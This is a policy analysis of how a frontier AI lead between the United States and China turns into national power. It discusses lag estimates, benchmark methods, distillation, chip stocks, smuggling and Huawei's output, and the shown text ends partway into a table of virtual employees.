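# How a Lead in Frontier AI Becomes National Power, and Where It Fails To

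## The steps between a better model and a stronger country

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national strength, and the two main rivals, the United States and China, both expect it to make them richer and more secure. American companies build the most capable models. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang estimated their lead over Chinese competitors at six to nine months. Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly to protect that lead. Beijing's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, according to the think tank Brookings. A better model does not make a country richer or more secure by itself. Somebody has to run it at scale on worthwhile work, and the gains have to end up where the country can use them.

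### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a computer program that has learned how to do a task from examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer as older software does. The models in this rivalry are general-purpose, so a single one can summarise a contract, write computer code and plan a holiday. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a frontier model of two years ago is ordinary now. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large international group of researchers (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

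To train a model, developers first expose it to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time someone uses it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model asked for a travel itinerary applies what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs recur with every request. Inference costs have also grown because many newer models work through a problem in explicit intermediate steps before they answer.

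Making better models and letting more people use existing ones both require compute, the processing power of AI chips, so a country short of chips faces a choice between them. Analysts can measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100.

Developers also decide how to release a model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's own or rented servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can charge them, watch for misuse or cut them off. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take them back, although users still need chips to run them. Rivals can learn even from a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model to imitate its outputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot push the frontier forward, because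 it needs an existing model to copy. It can bring a weaker developer closer to the frontier at low cost.

### What counts as national power

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) adopts a definition of national power that covers all the resources and capabilities a nation can draw on to pursue its goals. That is too broad to track, so from here on the term means three parts of it that are easier to observe: the size and growth of the economy, the military force that a government can actually use, and influence over other states. These can change independently. A country may grow richer without becoming any harder to defeat, and a small economy can influence larger ones if it makes something they cannot do without. *AI’s Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) makes a similar point about the past decade, when countries drew influence from both their overall wealth and "narrow but critical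 points of leverage".

Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power by its total compute and the number of frontier models it can field, counted by generation. They take the idea from air forces, where a fleet of fifth-generation fighters would fare well against a larger second-generation fleet. The analogy works best where AI systems compete directly, as in cyberattack and defence. It fits most of an economy poorly, because last year's model can still handle a hospital's paperwork just as well after another country builds a better one. The measure also covers only inputs, and a country can have plenty of compute and models but get little out of them.

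### Six steps, and where a gain can disappear

Analysts divide the path from inputs to power in different ways. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) has three layers: capability (hardware and models), scaling factors (finance and energy), and sources of power (society and the economy, the military). Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and others to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Six steps are enough to follow a gain from the laboratory to the state:

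1. The quality of the models: what the country's best systems can do, and how far ahead of other countries' systems they are.
2. The amount of AI that the country can run. Chips, data centres and electricity set the limit, and a country with a superb model and few chips has to ration it.
3. The share of work in which people use it. Adoption is the decision of one firm, agency or person to use a technology regularly, and many may decide against it or put it off.
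4. The value added per use. An hour saved on drafting is worth little if the draft then waits a week for approval.
5. Who keeps that value. It may go to the developer as profit, to customers through lower prices, or to people in other countries.
6. What the state can do with it: tax it, turn it into weapons or intelligence, or bargain with it abroad.

A simple example shows how much the later steps can change the outcome. Take two neighbouring countries of equal size whose entire output comes from workshops. The first invents a machine that raises a workshop's output by 20 per cent and installs it in one workshop in ten. The second builds a cruder copy that raises output by only 15 per cent, but installs it in four workshops in ten. National output rises by 2 per cent in the first country and 6 per cent in the second. Now suppose the second country respects the first's patent and pays it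 half of what the copies earn. The first country's gain rises to 5 per cent and the second's falls to 3, though the machines are unchanged. If the copies also need a spare part that only the first country makes, that country's government can threaten to withhold the part.

The numbers are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. The effects of the steps multiply, so a large gain at one step can shrink to almost nothing at the next.

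The last step is not automatic, because private companies own the frontier models in the United States, and a government may depend on a leading domestic company that it cannot simply command. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal funding for non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Segal also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran.

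Not every gain passes through all six steps in order. Revenue from users pays for the next round of training, and a better model may persuade more firms to adopt AI. Some uses also need very few users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency looking for flaws to exploit would not need the rest of the economy to adopt AI. The six steps are therefore a better guide to economic growth than to cyber operations, where a model can have an effect in fewer steps.

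### Catch-up and diffusion

AI spreads in two ways that are easy to confuse. In catch-up, a rival acquires capabilities that the leader already has, as when a Chinese lab matches last winter's best American model. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the firms, public bodies and households of one economy, such as when hospitals in Ohio start to draft discharge letters with AI.

Writers on AI policy often use "diffusion" for both catch-up and diffusion as defined above. Masoud's *Diffuse and Democratize* (2026) describes breakthroughs that are easy to imitate "once techniques diffuse", but also praises countries that diffuse AI across their own economy and institutions. The Biden administration named its January 2025 rules on access to advanced chips around the world the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI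 Races in Africa* (2026) uses the word differently, for African developers' adoption of foreign models. Neither definition above covers use abroad, which mainly affects profits and influence.

The distinction between catch-up and diffusion matters because fast catch-up shrinks the leader's advantage, while fast diffusion at home increases what the leader gets out of it. Export controls on chips may slow catch-up, but they do not lead American firms to use AI. An open-weight release can speed up both processes, since it gives domestic firms and foreign developers the same cheap model.

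Matching a model and putting it to use take different amounts of time. Suppose that rivals need eight months to match a model and that firms need ten years to reorganise their work around it. For most of that decade, firms in the follower country will have a model as good as the one that firms in the leading country are still learning to use. The leader will keep its eight-month lead by producing newer models, but that lead is worth only what the latest eight months of progress add to the work that firms are ready to hand over. That may be very little when progress is slow, or a great deal if the newest model can do a job that no earlier model could.

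### Does the best model win?

On one view, the country with the best models gains a lasting edge that may become decisive, meaning so large, or growing so fast, that rivals can no longer restore the balance. More chips allow more experiments, which turn up better methods, and models that help with research speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. It expects new military capabilities to reach the field "in weeks, not years". Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit from tighter limits on Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check its premises. Segal suggests that countries behind the top two may never catch up if frontier models keep demanding enormous resources and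 can also improve themselves. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, makes a looser version of the argument: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", though the largest ecosystem need not be the one with the best model.

The opposing view is that rivals soon match any model and that wide use decides who becomes stronger. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has done the most to develop the second claim, drawing on the history of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, improve over time and are useful in most industries. Ding writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic, that such technologies took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. Ding had earlier proposed, in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial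 Intelligence Race* (2025), that the race be seen as a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to a finish line. Another think tank, CNAS (2025), argued that the United States will not win simply because OpenAI's models beat Chinese ones on tests. People who agree on the importance of wide use can still disagree about who is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already lead by years in putting AI to use. Ding thinks the United States is ahead, and cites cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate.

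Anthropic calls model quality the most important front but "not sufficient", and accepts that China could overcome a deficit in quality by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. Ding accepts that AI could break the historical pattern, especially if it accelerates its own development, but gives a reason for doubt. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor machine output, and had to redefine an engineer's job. Ding infers that a whole economy or army would need far longer to adapt. That seems likely, but the team did reorganise, and the anecdote is little evidence of how much of the adjustment better models could take over.

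The remaining disagreement between Anthropic and Ding is mostly about timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding argues that if AI's effect on national power is at least ten years away, the benefits of chip controls look smaller and the drawbacks larger, above all the risk of pushing China into building its own advanced chip industry.

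## How large the lead is and how quickly rivals close it

Anthropic and Ding disagree about how much a lead of some months is worth, but nobody observes the length of a lead directly. Analysts estimate it from test scores and release dates, and their estimates depend a good deal on how they combine the two.

### From test scores to months

In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI documents its method unusually well.

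The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Models take the place of pupils, and the tasks in benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted one trend line of ability against release date for the best American models and another for the best Chinese ones, and measured the gap between the two lines in time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

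CAISI reports ability in points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week as V4 Pro, scored 1260. V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points makes 2.3 triplings, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has 12.5 times the odds of success on any given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so what this does to the chance itself depends on where V4 Pro starts:

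| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

A firm that wants routine letters drafted would hardly notice which of the two models it had. The lead matters on hard tasks, and it can also matter on long jobs made of easy steps. If a job has 50 steps that must all succeed, and nobody checks the work in between, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the job 8 per cent of the time. At 99.6 per cent a step, it finishes about 80 per cent of the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software work. In September, both open-weight and closed models could do jobs of less than eight hours, but only closed models could do jobs of eight to 12 hours. Open-weight models could do those longer jobs about four months later.

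The factor of 12.5 comes from the fitted model, and the gap in scores on whole benchmarks is smaller. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent, a ratio of about 4.5 in the odds. A gap of roughly this size is to be expected when a test mixes tasks of very different difficulty, because both models pass the easy ones and fail the hardest. A single ability score also hides how much the gap varies between tests. On one of the mathematics tests, the two models tied at 96 per cent.

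### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates run from about one month to more than a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and, for each day since 2023, calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. A second Epoch AI analysis compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. *How far behind are open models?* separates 17 benchmarks by whether their questions are public or private. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, covered its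 successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
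| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 1 to 3 months on one index, 4 to 6 on another |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | November to December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap has "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reports, because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. The Index gives no estimate in months. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The best models are rated around 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, enough for voters to prefer the leader's answer in roughly 56 comparisons out of 100. But the ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would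 shrink the same lead to 1.6 per cent without changing how people vote.

The 40-point lead on Arena is more useful than the percentage because it can be compared with CAISI's scores. According to CAISI's later report on Kimi K3, 400 of its points multiply the odds by ten, so they are nearly the same size as Arena's. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model already on sale in March, beat V4 Pro by about 200 points on CAISI's tests, although V4 Pro came out more than two months later. So a lead that Arena's voters could barely see was several times as large on difficult tasks with a right answer. Voters cannot reward ability that their questions do not require. Arena may be the better guide for an office that asks similar questions, but it provides little evidence of how models would perform on the hardest work a country could give AI.

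The choice of test made a large difference for V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the scores, and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 46 per cent to 79 on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles. Public tests can overstate a model's ability because developers may train on similar material or fail to remove the test's own questions from their training data.

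Private tests have faults too, and *How far behind are open models?* lists several that would exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics tests and has access to most of its problems. Even so, the private figure of eight to ten months is probably a better measure of the gap on unfamiliar work, because a firm's own problems are not in any public test.

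Kimi K3 caused the largest disagreement over the size of the lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its wins over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of web-page coding. Moonshot, K3's developer, published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. The 35 covered no cyber security, biology or long documents and little serious mathematics, as scaling01 points out. K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model in early results on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking tasks, while top American models averaged 76.2. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

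The size of a lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which includes the waiting time between releases, but it also counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference could plausibly be noise. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six.

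Trend lines are even less reliable. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag of open-weight models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, using another index from the same testing company. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously, because the average lag over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

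All these estimates date a capability from the day a model went on sale, but American labs have kept some models back. The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had some version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. scaling01 estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public from June. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by 4 November, five months after Fable 5 came out, seven months after partners got Mythos Preview and more than eight months after Anthropic's staff did. These figures are rough, because the comparison mixes two indexes and Moonshot must also have had its model for a while before releasing it. They still suggest that release dates can understate the lead by a few months.

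Cost also affects the comparison. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A buyer with a fixed budget may get more useful work from a cheap model that is eight months behind than from the newest one. But a low price does not always mean that a model needs little computing. Moonshot's scores for K3 all came from its highest effort setting, which, thezvi notes, typically generates far more text than American models do in similar tests. The extra computing this takes matters to a country short of chips, even if the customer pays less.

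### What "several generations" means

Some writers count the lead in model generations instead, which is worse because a generation has no fixed length. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 29 months later, in August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, about one release every two months. A lead of three generations could mean more than seven years or about six months. If a generation lasts two months, the eight months in CAISI's estimate amount to four generations.

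Months are a better measure, but the amount of progress in a month varies. According to thezvi, "the months are denser now", so a shorter lag can hide as much progress as a longer one did before. CAISI's figures imply that the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight months, a rate that triples the odds of solving a task every three and a half months. Epoch AI's index shows only a mild acceleration, from about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's figures therefore suggest that the shorter lags of 2026 reflect some real catching up.

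### How rivals catch up

A follower benefits from knowing that something can be done, and the leader cannot easily remove this advantage. The leader pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, while the follower can spend its money on an approach already known to work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early step-by-step reasoning model, but did not publish how it trained the model. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its test scores 4.3 months later. DeepSeek could also study o1's answers, so the case does not show how much it helped just to know that such a model was possible.

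Followers can learn a leader's methods from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Leading American labs now disclose much less about their methods, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes technical reports along with its weights, so methods no longer spread through publication mainly from the United States to China.

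Open weights save a follower most of the cost of training, but they do little to help China catch the United States, because the best American models are closed. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Countries with no frontier lab gain the most from open weights, because their developers can start from a Chinese model about three months behind the best model on sale.

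People take know-how with them when they change employers, including knowledge of what failed, which labs rarely publish. The flow of technical experts into the United States has slowed to a trickle, according to a Stanford report described in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). That deprives American labs of recruits and may leave more of them for rivals. But a drop in arrivals does not show that departing staff are taking American methods with them.

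American officials worry most about rivals catching up through distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

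Some distillation takes place on a much larger scale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use in their terms of service. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and developers elsewhere use it too.

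It is unclear how much of the catch-up distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. On the index most favorable to Kimi K3, scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would heavy tuning for well-known tests. Even with distillation, a lab still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on.

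### Abiri's case against a durable lead

Rivals have so many ways to catch up that a lead may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), raises this doubt in arguing against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop oversight of AI to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and racing ahead makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three premises. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and concludes that countries are trading permanent safety for a temporary advantage.

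The percentages that Abiri quotes are weak support. They come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index and have the same defect as the 2.7 per cent figure in the 2026 edition. They also stopped falling. If the gap had kept shrinking at the rate Abiri quotes, China would have taken the lead by the middle of 2025, but an American model was still ahead in March 2026, even by this measure. The lead looks more secure when measured in time. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index was American, and the best Chinese model was always at least four months behind.

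Abiri is right about individual capabilities, since Chinese models have usually matched those of the best American model within a year or so. The United States has stayed ahead by producing new capabilities as fast as rivals matched the old ones. This kind of lead can last for years, but only if the country keeps funding new advances.

This correction weakens the premise more than it weakens the case against dropping safety rules. Suppose an American lab skips the safety review for each model and so releases every model one month earlier. A seven-month lead grows to eight months and stays there, because the time saved does not add up from one model to the next. Rivals can also start distilling each model a month sooner, which reverses part of the gain, and the country goes without a safety review for every model. This is a poor trade unless a single month is worth a great deal, as it might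 be if AI came to speed up its own development.

American officials have already accepted a small loss of this kind. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Nightly, they held back the public release of the latest American models for several weeks because they feared hackers would use them. The labs still had the models during that time, so a delay in release reduces the lead less than a delay in development would, although it keeps customers waiting.

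### The squeeze on Chinese labs in late 2026

Abiri's argument also depends on rivals being able to keep catching up as easily as before, and by November 2026 that had become less certain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another leading Chinese lab, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. A US rule of 19 November on the use of American chips in overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026)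 lists DeepSeek among the labs whose flagship models have stalled.

This is early evidence, and much of it comes from unnamed sources. AI companies miss deadlines for many reasons, and Moonshot's estimate depends on a complete cut-off. Z.AI did release a smaller model that same week, GLM-5.4, which the company says can match models about three times its size because of a new design.

Restricting chips and restricting distillation probably do more together than either does alone. Distillation helps a lab make up for scarce chips, and plentiful chips let a lab do more of its own training and experiments. For years Washington limited China's access to chips while American models stayed fairly easy to query, so Chinese labs could rely on distillation. The months after November 2026 will also test the official view of how much distillation matters. If it was the main cause of the catch-up, the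 lag should grow noticeably wherever the safeguards hold, even at labs that still have enough chips.

American labs could widen the gap further by keeping their best models to themselves, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. But American firms could not use those models either, and the labs would lose the revenue, so the country would get less out of a larger capability lead. Labs could instead serve only customers whose identity they have checked. This would keep most of the revenue, but Chinese labs have already shown that they can operate through large numbers of accounts.

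Moonshot estimated that Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months and each starts three months behind, its lag will climb to nine months just before each new release and average six. With a year between releases, the lag would peak at 15 months and average nine. Smaller updates and releases by other Chinese labs would make China's lag shorter than that, and K3.1 Pro did follow K3 within four months. Weaker models, which are likely if Moonshot has less compute for training, would make it longer. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes to lock in, would therefore require Moonshot to release models less often and further behind, and other Chinese labs not to fill the gap.

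## How much AI a country can run

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best American models with far fewer chips, because training one good model takes only a small part of a large country's compute. Running the model for a whole economy takes more chips as more people use it, so a country can nearly match its rival's best model and still run much less AI.

### Heim's argument

Lennart Heim, who studies the role of compute in AI policy, set out this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). It has five steps:

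1. Training a frontier model uses only a fraction of a leading country's compute. A country with much less can therefore match a single model by concentrating its chips on it.
2. A model also needs compute every time someone uses it. If AI systems are "virtual employees", like remote colleagues whom nobody meets in person, the number that an economy can employ depends directly on its chips.
3. The United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China.
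4. It can therefore employ proportionally more AI, in work from drug discovery to logistics and AI research itself.
5. That work raises productivity and speeds up innovation, so the advantage in compute grows into a broader economic one.

Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer copies at a higher cost and has no lines to spare for experiments. For China, that means fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less AI to sell abroad.

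Heim also expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025, but they did not. The argument still holds, because a country that trails in both models and chips is worse off than one that trails only in chips.

Recent figures support the claim that training one model takes little of a country's compute. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is about 1.5 per cent of the nearly two million H100-equivalents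 China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Labs also use compute for many experiments before the final run, but China clearly has enough chips for several serious attempts.

The "ten times" figure is harder to defend, because Heim's own chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of total compute and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. By Heim's logic, China could then employ about 50 per cent more virtual employees than the text implies.

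### Counting a country's chips

Later estimates of the ratio range from about seven to more than 13. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to work out where AI chips have ended up. It finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about ten per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead, and finds that Chinese companies owned just over five per cent at the end of 2025. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts it at seven to one.

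| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Heim) | Total capacity, 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI | Compute acquired since 2022, by country | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 13 |
| Parrack | Compute advantage, October 2026 | | | About 9 |
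| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | Compute capacity, November 2026 | | | About 7 |

The highest ratio comes from counting chips by owner rather than by location. This method adds all the chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to the American total, including those in other countries. Unlike the count by location, it also leaves out chips that reached China in violation of US export controls.

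Smuggling could explain most of the difference between estimates of five and ten per cent for China's share. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million of these, or six per cent. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would raise China's total to nearly 1.9 million, or nine per cent. But the estimate for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent. The American share, at 72 per cent, would then be between five and ten times as large. The estimates from Heim's chart, Wang and Parrack all fall within the range that uncertainty about smuggling alone would produce.

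China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, gives China 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only ten per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. It also puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent, so the gap was still widening. Even ten per cent may overstate China's capacity, because H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications and the software for Chinese chips is less mature. China also discloses little about its data centres, so the figure could instead be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese computing clusters, which include only verified systems, are a lower bound.

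A ratio of about seven is a reasonable middle estimate, but it would be a mistake to base much on the difference between six and nine.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with exports. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly left legal supply chains. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reduces the overall total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gives a median estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplies the likely number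 of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000.

The rough agreement between the two sides is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and journalists missed. Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so Malaysia alone could account for more than a quarter of the median estimate.

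China's other source is its own industry, led by Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output would be worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than four per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about four per cent for 2026, falling to two per cent in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. These percentages compare only the two companies. They count all of Nvidia's chips, though it sells to many countries, and they leave out China's other chip makers and Google's own chips, which add millions of H100-equivalents to the American side.

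In 2026, Huawei's chip output is limited most by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. US controls restrict Huawei's access to foreign-made memory of this kind, and Chinese makers have only begun to produce it in quantity. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind. Another 430,000 use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about one per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

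Earlier Chinese chips also relied on foreign parts. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million processor pieces that reached Huawei through a Chinese front company, enough for about a million H100-equivalents. This far exceeds any single smuggling case. Because Huawei relied on these parts, its past output is a poor guide to what China can produce once such supplies end.

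If China had added only Huawei's chips to its stock in 2026, it would have ended the year with about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year is larger than the world's stock at the start of the year, so China's share of the world's stock would have fallen from nine per cent to about six, or lower once other American chips are included. To hold its share, China has to keep importing, smuggling or renting chips. Wang notes that Beijing causes some of the shortage itself by restricting purchases of Nvidia chips to make labs buy domestic ones.

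### From chips to agents: an illustration

The example below gives a rough number of Heim's "virtual employees" for two countries whose chip stocks are close to those of the United States and China at the end of 2025. It counts agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
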